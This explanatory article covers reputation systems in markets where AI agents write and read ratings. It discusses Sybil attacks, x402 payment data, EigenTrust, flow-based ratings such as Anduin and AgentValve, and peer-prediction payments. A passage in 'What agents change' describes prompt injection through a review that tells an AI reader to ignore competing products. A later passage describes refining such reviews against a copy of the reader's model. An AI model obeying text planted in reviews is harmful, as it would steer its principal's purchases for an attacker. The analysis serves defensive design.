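# Reputation systems when AI agents write and read the reviews

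## How rating systems work, and what changes when agents write and read the ratings

A reputation system collects reports of past dealings and shows them, usually as a score, to those deciding whether to deal with the same party. Examples include star ratings on shopping sites, seller feedback on eBay and driver scores in ride-hailing apps. These systems let strangers trade even when they have no acquaintance in common and would never go to court over a small loss.

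Until recently, people wrote and read the ratings. AI agents can now do both. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as buying or rating, for a person or organisation (the agent's principal). An AI reviewer is an agent that writes a rating or review. An AI reader is an agent that uses ratings to decide what to buy or whom to deal with.

### The two problems that ratings address

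Buyers often cannot judge quality before they pay. Suppose half the translation services in a market do work worth $10 and the other half do work worth $2. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $6. If good work costs $7 to produce, the good services leave and only the bad ones remain. Economists call this adverse selection. If a score separates the two groups, buyers will pay up to $10 for good work, and the good services can stay.

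Quality can also change after the sale. A seller who already has the money can save effort on the job, which economists call moral hazard. Ratings work against it by making shoddy work today cost sales tomorrow, and a little algebra shows when that is enough. Let a seller with a good record earn a margin *m* on each sale, and let *s* be what it saves by cheating on one. Let *d*, a number below 1, be the weight it puts on the next sale relative to the present one, including the chance that no next sale comes. Let *q* be the probability that cheating leads to a rating that ruins the record. Honest work pays as long as

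*s* ≤ *q* × *m* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

With a margin of $1 and *d* at 0.9, a good record is worth $9 in future sales. A seller who could save $5 by cheating stays honest if buyers report at least 56% of bad jobs. If they report only a third, cheating has an expected loss of only $3, so it is profitable. Most attacks on reputation systems reduce the right-hand side of this inequality, either for the attacker or for a rival.

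### One rating, from purchase to the next choice

Suppose a research agent buys a company record from a data service for one cent. Half the fields are empty, so the agent rates the service two stars out of five. The platform averages that rating with the others and shows 4.1 beside the listing. Another agent sorts the listings by score and picks a competitor. An attacker can interfere at each of these steps, and also before the purchase.

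In a Sybil attack, one controller creates many identities to gain more influence than one participant should have. This doesn't change any score by itself, but it supplies the accounts for most other attacks. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. If a new name and a few starter sales cost $1, the seller in the example above risks only $1 by cheating, instead of $9. Platforms can respond by distrusting newcomers, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

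Many platforms accept ratings only from paying customers. A seller with Sybil identities can get around this by using them to buy from itself, which costs it only the fees. Ballot stuffing is giving false high ratings to help a seller, and bad-mouthing is giving false low ratings to harm one. Collusion is when raters coordinate with each other or with sellers to distort scores, whether or not a single party controls the raters.

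How far false ratings move a score depends on how the platform combines ratings. With a plain average, a service that has 40 honest ratings averaging 3.5 needs 80 false five-star ratings to reach 4.5. A service with four honest ratings at the same average needs only eight, so services with few ratings are easier to promote. Bad-mouthing a rival takes fewer false ratings than promotion. Seven one-star ratings pull a rival with 40 ratings from 4.5 to just under 4, which hides it from readers who filter out services below four stars.

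A seller can exploit a rating system without any false ratings. The seller does 200 small jobs well, earns 200 five-star ratings, and then cheats on the large orders that this record attracts. After ten one-star complaints, the average is still 4.8. A filter for fake reviews can't detect the scheme because every review is true. In the inequality, *s* has risen sharply, and *d* has dropped to zero because the seller isn't planning another sale. Weighting ratings by the size and date of the transaction helps, but it also slows honest sellers who want to move up to larger work.

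### What agents change

With agents, creating identities and reviews takes very little effort or money. A person who wants fifty reviewer accounts has to set up fifty e-mail addresses, while a program can generate fifty blockchain wallets in a moment and have a language model write in fifty voices. Payment records from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service within an ordinary web request, show how many wallets a few operators can control. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) traced x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. It took the 112 busiest wallets to account for half of all payments, but only three operators once wallets that shared a source of funds were grouped together.

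The same work found that honest agents show the signs that fraud investigators look for in other markets: round-the-clock activity, regular timing, identical amounts and many accounts with one funder. Honest agents are automated, they pay fixed prices per request, and a legitimate wallet provider may fund thousands of them from one treasury. This makes fakes harder to filter out, so Ling and colleagues relied mainly on whether money ever left the group of linked wallets. That test needs payment data and would not work on a site that has only review text.

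Even if every reviewer is honest, their errors may not be independent. Averaging many ratings works because individual errors cancel, but reviewers that run on the same model may share its blind spots. If *n* equally accurate reviewers have errors that correlate at *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred or even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to only about three independent ones, so the displayed number of ratings greatly overstates the evidence.

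A person skims perhaps a dozen reviews, while an agent can read all of them, compare dates, notice repeated phrasing and give suspect reviews less weight. But a language model takes in the reviews and its principal's request as one body of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An agent might obey a line in a review that a person would find merely amusing, such as an instruction to ignore all competing products.

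The most hopeful change is that agents could ease the shortage of ratings. Most human buyers never leave one, which keeps *q* low. An agent already knows whether the response arrived, how long it took and whether it fitted the requested format, and it could report every purchase with almost no effort. With *q* near 1, the seller in the example would face the full $9 loss. So far this has not happened. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites a total of fewer than 4,000 ratings under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard with public registries for agents' identities and feedback about them. Rating there is optional and mainly benefits other buyers, and someone still has to tell the agent to leave ratings.

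### Three situations that are easy to confuse

AI readers of human reviews are already common. Visits to American retail sites from AI services on Cyber Monday rose 91% in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), and ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. Adobe counted people clicking on links, however, so a person still made the final choice. According to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026), agents themselves placed about one in 6,150 orders. Such orders are growing fast from that small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, found that agents completed 197 times as many orders as in the previous year's peak season, at an average of $218. In all these cases the weak point is the AI that reads the reviews. The reviews themselves still come from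 the same mixture of honest customers and paid fakes.

A seller can also have a chatbot write two hundred fake reviews for people to read. The chatbot makes fakes faster to produce and better written, so readers can no longer spot them by their clumsy wording. But hidden instructions don't work on human readers, and the old defences, such as checking purchases and watching for bursts of new accounts, still apply.

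When AI agents both write and read the reviews, false reports are easy to produce, the text of a review can manipulate its readers, and there may be no person checking either side. An attacker who knows which model the readers use can also test versions of a review on a copy of that model until one works. Evidence from the other two situations applies only in part. For instance, an experiment in which a shopping assistant falls for fake human reviews doesn't show whether AI reviewers would report honestly.

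### How much agents trade with one another today

AI would most naturally both give and receive ratings when agents buy from other agents, or at least from automated services. These purchases are easiest to observe on the x402 protocol, because its payments settle on public blockchains. A program requests something, the server replies with a price, the program signs a payment, and an intermediary called a facilitator relays it to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

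Several groups have counted the payments, including Ramji and colleagues at Circle, which issues USDC, the dollar-pegged token used to settle almost all of these payments. Hodge (2026) did a count for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs in *Who's Actually Paying?*. The data company Bitquery published its count in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis.

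| Count | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramji and colleagues | 23 March to 26 August 2026 | 16 | 66.1 million | $6.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | five, including Base | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
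| Grigera Naón | mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Base | over 138 million | not given |

The billions in Bitquery's row include every transfer that looks like an x402 payment on a blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment leaves the same trace as any other authorised transfer of USDC, so a count by trace alone gives an upper bound. In Bitquery's count, 88% of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Two repeating loops accounted for 83% of the payments Bitquery classed as agents' own. In one loop, a single wallet had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days. Outside the loops, about 2.2 million agent payments a month remained.

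The totals in the tens of millions also overstate independent trade. Ling and colleagues classed 21% of payments as fictitious because wallets paid themselves or money circled within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, though a cluster could include real customers of a platform that holds their wallets for them. Independent trade was therefore between $188,000, the sum that can be shown to have reached a service listed in the protocol's public catalogue, and $20.3 million.

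Hodge used a different method, excluding self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the $25.6 million left, 0.6% to 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over about sixteen months, looked like the work of AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. Hodge assumes that an agent's payments vary in amount, so an agent that pays one service the same price every time would count as a script, and Hodge accepts that the range may be too low. Some of these doubts presumably also apply to Ramji and colleagues' $6.1 million.

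There is little verified trade outside x402. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026) repeats a figure of over $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on Virtuals, a platform for creating and owning AI agents, but notes that it is unaudited. Even on x402, many sellers are data services that don't use AI. The evidence suggests that there are agents on both sides of the market, but its genuine size could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million a year. In the Chainalysis figures, the payment count grew from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million on Base, but an operator can inflate this count at almost no cost.

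A reputation system would be hard to run in this small market. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data is one cent, so a safeguard that costs a cent per purchase doubles the price. Most sellers also have too little history for ratings to be useful. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of July's sellers on Base took any payment in August, and that nine in ten of August's sellers were new. A seller who returns under a new identity to escape bad ratings is therefore hard to tell from the rest. Ratings could be of some use for the about 1,300 sellers with ten or more payments in July, since roughly three quarters of them were still trading a month later.

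### Four answers

Designers have proposed four broad ways to keep such ratings honest. A buyer can trust only ratings that reach it through its own dealings, weighting other buyers' ratings by what they have in common with it, as payment-based ratings built on x402 data do. The system can pay reviewers for honesty, for example through peer prediction, which rewards a reviewer for how well its report predicts other reviewers' reports, so the system doesn't need to know the truth. It can have a seller stake money on a claim (a warrant), which the seller loses if someone shows the claim is false. Or buyers can rely on a third party that identifies participants, screens their reviews or tests the services itself.

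## First answer: trust ratings that arrive through one's own dealings

Personalised ratings give weight to a rater only if a chain of past dealings links the rater to the reader, so two readers can see different scores for the same seller. An attacker can create ten thousand wallets and pass money among them, but cannot make a payment from someone else's wallet. Fake accounts (Sybils) that have dealt only with each other therefore carry no weight, however many there are. To gain weight, they must do business with outsiders, which usually costs money. The method suits tiny purchases because nobody has to check identities or judge whether a review sounds sincere.

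### Kasbah, Sporas and Histos

Software agents used reputation scores long before language models existed. In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace of the 1990s, people created agents to buy or sell books and CDs, giving each agent a desired price, a worst acceptable price and a deadline. The agent looked for counterparts and haggled with them. How it bargained depended partly on the reputation of the person on the other side.

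Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, described problems with ratings in such markets and on the auction sites of the time. A limit of one rating per pair of users did not stop staged sales, because one person could register under many names. On eBay, a seller's score was the sum of recent ratings, so the score could still rise for someone who cheated in one sale out of five.

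Their first remedy, Sporas, keeps one public score for each user, between 0 and 3,000. Let *R* be the seller's score, *T* the rater's own score, and *W* the new rating, which runs from 0.1 for terrible to 1 for perfect. After each rating,

change in *R* = *f* × *T* × (*W* − *R* / 3000) / *k*.

Here *k* is roughly the number of recent ratings that count, and *f* is a damping factor that stays close to 1 until a score gets well above 2,000. A seller's score rises when a rating is better than the score predicts, and rises more if the rater has a high score. Old ratings count for less over time, so in a simulation a seller who built up a good reputation and then turned to fraud lost that reputation within 20 ratings. No score can fall below a newcomer's, so sellers have no reason to whitewash. Zacharia and Maes considered the rule's harsh treatment of honest newcomers its major limitation.

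Weighting each rating by the rater's score reduces the influence of new fake identities (Sybils) but doesn't eliminate it. If everyone started at zero, no rating would have any effect, so no score could rise. In one of their simulations, users therefore started at 300. With that starting score and *k* at 10, a hundred new identities that each gave one perfect rating would raise a seller's score from 1,500 to about 2,400.

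Histos, their second rule, gives each reader a different score. It follows ratings from the reader to the people they have rated, then to the people those people have rated, up to a set number of steps. It averages the ratings at the end of these paths, weighting each rater by the reader's opinion of that rater, whether direct or derived from ratings along the path. Suppose a reader has rated one trader 0.9 and another 0.6. The first trader gave a seller 0.6, and the second gave the same seller 0.9. The seller's score for this reader is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72, or 2,160 on the full scale. A thousand Sybils with perfect ratings would not change it unless someone along the reader's paths had rated one of them well.

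Zacharia and Maes tested this on two colluding users whose true quality was 900 and 600. Each got a perfect score from a friend in every other transaction. Plain averages put them at 1,921 and 1,781, while Histos put them at 960 and 619 for a reader who had never dealt with either. But Histos needs a dense web of ratings, and it falls back on Sporas where no path of ratings connects the reader to the seller.

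### EigenTrust and its trusted starting points

In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, some participants (peers) answered almost any request with a decoy file. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed giving every peer a score based on transitive trust, the idea that peers who send good files are probably also honest about who else sends them.

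Each peer rates every other peer by the number of good downloads it received from that peer minus the number of bad ones. It then sets negative ratings to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. The result, *c*(*i*, *j*), is the share of its trust that peer *i* gives to peer *j*. The score of *j* is the sum of these shares, each weighted by the score of the peer that gave it. Since every score depends on the others, the calculation starts from a guess and repeats until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. A peer's score is also the fraction of time a visitor would spend there if they moved from peer to peer at random, with the shares as the probabilities for each move.

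A ring of liars who vouch only for each other would trap this visitor. EigenTrust therefore sends the visitor back, with probability *a* at each step, to one of a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers:

*t*(*j*) = (1 − *a*) × Σ *c*(*i*, *j*) *t*(*i*) + *a* × *p*(*j*),

where *t* is the score, the sum runs over all peers *i*, and *p*(*j*) is zero for everyone except the pre-trusted.

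In simulations where 40% of peers colluded and sent only decoys, using the scores cut bad downloads from about 87% of the total to about 10%. Honest peers' mistakes alone made 5% of downloads bad. Without the pre-trusted peers, colluding peers sharply raised their scores.

Colluders did better when they also did some honest work. When they sent good files half the time, 28% of all downloads were bad. They were more efficient when some acted as "spies", who sent only good files and gave all their trust to partners who sent only bad ones. About 500 good uploads then led to around 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as the same number of good uploads produced when every colluder mixed good files with bad.

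The return jumps limit a closed ring's gain but don't eliminate it. If honest peers send the visitor into the ring on a fraction *x* of steps, the ring's combined score settles at *x* / *a*. With *a* at 0.1, that is ten times the trust that came in from outside. Kamvar and colleagues also conceded that Sybils could flood the 10% of downloads set aside for peers with no score yet. They suggested an entry puzzle that a computer cannot solve, but this would not work in a market where the honest participants are also computers.

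### Why a rule that treats everyone alike fails

The more fundamental reason EigenTrust needs its pre-trusted peers is that no symmetric rating rule can withstand Sybil attacks, apart from trivial rules that give everyone the same score. Cheng and Friedman proved this in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005). As Traupman explains it, a rule is symmetric if reputations stay the same when the participants swap labels. Plain averages, sales counts and Google's original PageRank are all symmetric. A rule that gives extra weight to the reader's own suppliers is not symmetric, because it treats the reader differently from other participants.

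The proof works by copying the whole market. The attacker registers a Sybil for every participant and has the Sybils repeat, among themselves, every rating that the originals gave each other. The market now has two identical halves, with the top seller and its copy in matching positions. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of ratings, so it must give them equal scores. Because the attacker owns the copy, even an attacker with a very poor record can match the top seller's score without serving a single customer.

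An attacker doesn't need to copy everything. Loiseau's lecture notes *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the result, in which no symmetric rule can protect the ranking even if the attacker may add only one identity.

The theorem shows that an attack exists, but not how much it would cost. A symmetric rule could be safe in practice if each identity cost $100, or if each rating required a payment to someone the attacker does not control. The copied market is a realistic threat where wallets are free and Sybils can buy from each other while paying only the fees.

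The theorem does not apply to rules that start from one participant, because an attacker cannot replace that participant as the starting point. A Sybil double of a buyer may have the same purchase history, but the buyer's agent starts from its own wallet and never looks at the double's. EigenTrust applies the same principle, but all its readers share a starting point and so have to accept the designers' choice of whom to trust, whereas under personalised rules each reader supplies the starting point.

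Maximum flow is a particularly strict way to do this. It treats each rating or payment as a pipe with limited capacity, and a seller's score is the most that can flow from the reader to the seller. By a standard theorem, this equals the smallest total capacity that would have to be shut off to separate the two. Flow can reach an attacker's Sybils only through the pipes that lead from honest participants to the attacker. If there are two such pipes with a capacity of 10 each, no Sybil can score above 20, even if the Sybils connect to each other with pipes that have a capacity of a million. Sending flow around a loop doesn't raise a score either, so the tenfold gain in the EigenTrust ring disappears.

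According to Loiseau, maximum flow protects participants' scores against Sybils but not their ranking, probably because a participant can withdraw its own ratings to lower the scores of rivals whose flow passes through it. PathRank, which uses the single best path from the reader, protects both.

Many working systems have no such guarantee. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observed that these systems are safe only if they keep their algorithms secret, avoid high stakes or have side information about who is malicious. A flow limit holds even if the attacker knows the exact rule, so it suits public blockchains, where anyone can rerun the calculation.

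### Anduin: ratings from payment records

Anduin, the rating system that Ramji and colleagues published in November 2026, applies this approach to x402 payments. Its only input is who paid whom and how much, so it needs no reviews. The main test used payments from the previous 90 days.

The payments form a graph with buyers on one side and providers on the other. For a given buyer, the *known providers* are those it has already paid. Its *co-users* are other buyers who have paid at least one of the same providers. The *candidates* are providers that co-users have paid and the buyer has not. Every route to a candidate has three steps, from the buyer to a known provider, then to a co-user, then to the candidate. Anduin ignores everything outside these routes.

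Simpler rules on the same graph are easy to cheat. Ranking candidates by the number of co-users who paid them is a form of collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". An attacker can cheat this rule with many Sybils that each pay a small amount to a known provider and then pay the target. Ranking candidates by how much co-users paid them is even easier to cheat, because a single Sybil can make a tiny payment to a known provider and an enormous one to the target, which the attacker owns.

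Ramji and colleagues propose three ratings based on flow and illustrate the difference with an example. A buyer has paid provider *p* $4. One co-user has paid $8 each to *p* and the candidate, and another has paid $1 to each.

- The flow rating is the plain maximum flow. Everything must pass through the buyer's own $4, which the two co-users share, so the candidate's rating is 4.
- The summed rating gives each co-user its own copy of the buyer's $4. The first can pass on 4 and the second, with its $1 payments, only 1. The rating is 5.
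- The amplified rating also multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who paid both *p* and the candidate, here two, but lets the co-users draw on the resulting $8 as a common pool. The first co-user can now use all of it, and the rating is 8.

The two looser ratings exist because the plain one discards information. Several buyers who independently choose the same candidate provide better evidence than one buyer does, but under plain flow they compete for the same few dollars. As a result, 78% of buyers in the test had several candidates tied.

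The security argument is the same for all three. Suppose the attacker owns the target, and no honest buyer has paid it. Then every route to the target passes through one of the attacker's Sybil buyers, and each Sybil gets onto a route only by paying a known provider. Closing the pipes between the known providers and the Sybils would therefore stop all flow to the target. The total capacity of those pipes is *m*, the sum that the Sybils paid to honest providers, so the target's rating cannot exceed *m*. Splitting the money among more Sybils doesn't raise this limit. The plain flow rating also cannot exceed the buyer's own total spending, however much the attacker pays.

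In the example, an attacker has to pay *p* more than $8 to overtake the candidate under the amplified rating. Under collaborative filtering, the candidate has a score of two co-users, so three Sybils would beat it. They would make six payments at an average network fee of 1.7 cents, so the attack would cost about ten cents plus the small amount the Sybils pay *p*.

### The test on 813 buyers

A rating that never changes would be impossible to manipulate but useless, so Ramji and colleagues measured accuracy as well as attack cost. They computed ratings from payments up to 21 June 2026 and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything that month, and 813 of those went first to a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidates each, so a random guess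 would be right about once in 400 tries.

They added a target provider to the data and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to raise it to a given rank for all 813 buyers. Together, these buyers had spent $41,331 in the 90 days.

| Rating rule | True next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
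| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to capture. This is the best evidence so far that personalised ratings can work for agents. The comparison uses real payments, and both rules draw on the same records. Capturing a top-ten place costs only about eleven times as much, which matters if a buying agent compares several candidates before choosing. Overall usage looks well protected only because the leading provider was so far ahead that overtaking it would take 12.8 million fees.

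The figures for Anduin in the table weight each link by dollars plus fees. Other weights predicted choices slightly better. Weighting by the number of days on which a buyer paid a provider raised the amplified rating's hits to 25.5%. Payments spread over many days are also awkward to fake, because the attacker has to wait, but Ramji and colleagues left this weight out of the main cost comparison because they could not price the waiting.

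### Where the protection gives way

The proof assumes that the attacker runs none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker can get around this by selling something cheap and good. Once the buyer has paid for it, Sybils can pay that provider too, and the money stays with the attacker. Under the plain flow rating, the false trust that enters through the hostile provider cannot exceed what the buyer spent there. The other two ratings, which predict buyers' choices well, copy or multiply the buyer's spending for every co-user, so a single hostile provider can break them. If the buyer has spent $1 there, a thousand Sybils that each pass $1 through it and $1 on to the target would earn the target a rating of $1,000, for about $34 in fees. EigenTrust's spies worked in much the same way, providing honest service in one place to gain trust for fraud in another.

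Payments to an honest provider are not always a loss either, because the attacker receives the service and may use or resell it. A provider with many customers could also sell access to those customers by accepting the Sybils' payments and returning most of the money from an unrelated wallet. The payment graph would show a full-price sale, but the attacker might have paid only a tenth of *m*.

One payment can also support ratings for many listings. Once a Sybil has paid $100 to a known provider, it can give a rating of up to $100 to any number of the attacker's listings, since its payments to those listings cost the attacker only fees. An attacker could fill the top ten places with copies of one service. Or it could cheat under one listing until buyers notice, then move to the next, which starts with the same high rating as long as the original payments stay within the 90 days. So *m* limits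 each rating but not the total harm. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar gap in networks where participants do work for one another. It describes a parallel Sybil attack on maximum-flow scores and proposes stricter requirements than those Cheng and Friedman's protected rules meet.

A more basic problem is that payment shows adoption, not satisfaction. A co-user who paid $8 for an empty file raises the seller's rating as much as one who paid $8 for a good file. The proof excludes such payments by assuming that honest buyers pay only for genuine service. But a fraudster who deceives a few real buyers gets both their money and a better rating. Just over half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and the records don't show how many of those buyers left because they were disappointed.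 The accuracy test has the same problem, since it checks whether a rating predicted what buyers chose, not whether they chose well. The lack of negative ratings does prevent anyone from using them to bad-mouth a rival.

The cost of $8,259 covers all 813 buyers, but an attacker may want only one. Capturing first place for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, cost $291. The buyer's own spending doesn't determine the cost, because the attacker only has to overtake the current leader, which evidently had a rating below $300 for this buyer. In a thin market, even a large buyer may have few co-users who overlap with it much, so the attacker has little money from honest users to outbid. Collaborative filtering did far worse, at $1.86 for the same buyer. Capturing first place for all of the 79 biggest spenders, who accounted for 91% of the money, cost $5,490 under the amplified rating and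 $53 under collaborative filtering.

A buyer with no payment history has no known providers and therefore no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which makes their first purchases depend on whoever curates it. New providers stay unrated until a co-user pays them. In the test, no route reached about 9% of the providers that buyers went on to choose. That figure covers buyers with a history and excludes providers with only one customer. Where most sellers are weeks old, as Bitquery found on Base, far more of the market would have no rating.

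It is also unclear how many independent decisions the test contains. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but linked wallets may remain. Ling and colleagues found such wallets behind most x402 payments on Base. If some of the 813 buyers were wallets running the same script, each one's next purchase would be easy to predict from what the others had bought, which would make both collaborative filtering and Anduin look better than they are. The opposite problem arises when several agents share one wallet, because their unrelated purchases look like a single buyer's taste.

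### Limiting the loss instead of the rating

Several of these weaknesses come from using flow only to rank sellers. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) use it to decide whether to allow a payment. They are concerned about buying agents that pay more to sellers with better scores. Under ERC-8004, where the median fee for a forged rating is less than six cents, such an agent could lose almost any amount.

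In AgentValve, each link between two agents has a capacity in dollars, which measures how much one trusts the other. A buyer can pay a provider $5 only if the routes between them have at least $5 of free capacity. A program on the blockchain makes the payment and reserves that capacity in one step, so two purchases can't rely on the same dollar of trust. The buyer then reports on the work. A good or neutral report frees the capacity for later purchases, and a bad one removes it permanently.

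This stops an attacker from reusing one outlay. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to an attacker, it can take $20 from them in total, whether it uses one listing or a thousand. To gain more trust, the attacker has to provide further good service to honest buyers. If it cheats a buyer, that buyer's report closes the route the money took.

Negative reports make bad-mouthing possible again, however. A malicious buyer could make purchases through the links between honest agents, then use up the trust on those links with false complaints. AgentValve limits this in two ways. A buyer gains capacity towards honest agents only by paying honest providers and giving them good reports, and no route may exceed a maximum number of links, *H*. As a result, attackers can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar they pay to honest providers. With *H* at 4, an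 attacker who spends $100 on real services could destroy up to $300 of trust, which could still be worth the money to a competitor.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a graph built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 Sybils, and losses stayed within the limit. It cost between 4 and 21 cents to admit a common payment, which is too much for most purchases on x402 but would be reasonable for an order of $50. The first links come from participants called TrustRoots, which the design assumes are honest and which buyers do not choose. A new provider can pay a fee to get one of these links.

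Anduin can run on existing records, whereas AgentValve needs buyers to adopt a new payment system and report on their purchases before a deadline. AgentValve's limit on losses also depends on those reports. If an agent accepts plausible but wrong work and reports it as good, that report frees the same capacity for the next fraud.

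## Second answer: pay reviewers for honest reports

Payment records don't show whether buyers were satisfied, so a platform may want to pay them for reviews. If it pays a flat fee per review, a careless or bribed review earns as much as a careful one. It can't pay only for accurate reviews either, because it doesn't know the truth about the product.

Peer prediction instead scores each report against another reviewer's report on the same product. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) worked out the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with sites such as Amazon and eBay in mind.

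### From a report to a forecast

A simpler rule would pay two reviewers whenever they agree, but this can reward false reports about services with a strong reputation. Suppose that 90% of services with a certain record are good, that good services satisfy 80% of buyers, and that bad ones satisfy 30%. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 66% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. Under the agreement rule, this buyer can expect to earn more by reporting "good", so the first complaints about a declining seller may never appear.

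Miller and colleagues turn the report into a forecast instead. The platform estimates from past ratings how common good products are and how often good and bad products satisfy buyers. The reviewer only has to say what happened, and the platform then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that another reviewer of the same product will report a good experience. It pays the first reviewer according to how well this forecast fits the second reviewer's report.

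The payment must follow a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating its real belief. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a reviewer believes that a peer will report "good" with probability *b*, and the forecast puts this at *p*, the expected payment is

*b* × ln *p* + (1 − *b*) × ln(1 − *p*),

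which is highest when *p* = *b*. If the reviewer shares the platform's estimates, an honest report produces exactly this forecast. Honesty therefore pays best, provided that the peer is honest too.

### A worked example

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.5. A reviewer has a good experience with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad. After a good experience, the chance that the product is good rises to 0.73, so a peer will report a good experience with probability 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.66. After a bad experience, the same calculation gives 0.41. The expected logarithmic payments are:

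| Reviewer's experience | Chance that a peer reports "good" | Expected payment for reporting "good" | Expected payment for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.66 | −0.64 | −0.77 |
| Bad | 0.41 | −0.81 | −0.68 |

The honest report pays more in both rows. The platform can add a constant to make every payment positive, or scale up all the payments to strengthen the incentive, without changing which report pays best. The rule also works for the highly rated service above, but honesty after a bad experience pays only 0.04 more there, compared with 0.13 here. The platform therefore has to pay more to keep complaints honest as a seller's reputation improves.

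Multiplying the payments can also offset bribes. In this example, the platform must multiply them by about 7.5 cents to outweigh a one-cent bribe for a false "good". If the worst outcome pays nothing, the platform then pays an average of 3.3 cents for an honest review. A typical x402 purchase costs less than that, so an attacker could buy services through Sybils just to collect the review payments.

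Miller and colleagues show that a platform with at least three reviewers can avoid this expense by charging each reviewer what another one earned. The payments then add up to zero, but an honest reviewer also expects to earn nothing, so the scheme would do little to ease the shortage of ratings.

The method also assumes that a product's quality stays the same from one buyer to the next. That is reasonable for a fixed dataset, but a seller can serve one buyer well and cheat the next. The payments depend on a link between reviewers' experiences, and Miller and colleagues warned that such sellers could break it.

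### Collusion can pay more than honesty

If every reviewer in the example always reports "good", each scores ln 0.66, or about −0.41, while honest reviewers average −0.66. With the payments scaled to resist a one-cent bribe, reviewers who always report "good" earn 5.1 cents a review and honest reviewers earn 3.3. No reviewer gains by being the only one to report "bad", since that report would score −0.89.

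Miller and colleagues suggested choosing the peer at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two partners to help each other. That doesn't stop reviewers from always reporting "good", because they can do so without knowing who their peer will be. Making the payments add up to zero prevents the group as a whole from profiting.

Jurca and Faltings (2007) studied the problem in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, expecting software agents to exploit such opportunities. In their example, a plumber is expected, based on reputation, to do good work 75% of the time. The platform pays a client for a report only if it matches another client's, with $1.54 if both are positive and $2.62 if both are negative. Honest clients earn about $1.41 on average, but if all clients complain regardless of the work, they earn $2.62 each. Jurca and Faltings had already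 shown that every payment rule for positive-or-negative reports has this flaw if it compares a report with only one other.

They then considered four kinds of collusion. In the mildest, all reviewers follow the same strategy, perhaps on the advice of a website, and cannot share their earnings. Comparing each report with several others prevents this collusion. With four clients, a positive report about the plumber pays $6.29 if exactly two of the other three are positive, and a negative report pays $12.37 if exactly one of the other three is positive. Anyone who disagrees with an otherwise unanimous group gets a tiny reward, so if everyone reports "good", nobody earns anything and each client would do better by switching. Among strategies that don't involve chance, honesty becomes the only stable one that all four can share. An honest report now costs about $1.82.

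In the second case, colluding reviewers can take different roles. Under the payments just described, three clients can agree to report "good" while the fourth reports "bad", whatever the plumber does. The three earn $6.29 each, the fourth gets the tiny reward, and none gains by switching. Jurca and Faltings proved that no payment rule can rule out every arrangement of this kind. A designer can try to ensure that at least one member earns less than it would by reporting honestly, as the fourth client does here. This deters collusion only if members cannot compensate each other, which is easy for agents with blockchain wallets. If reviewers can coordinate their reports after using the product, no rule makes honesty strictly better, because once a reviewer knows what the others will report, its own experience no longer affects what each answer would pay.

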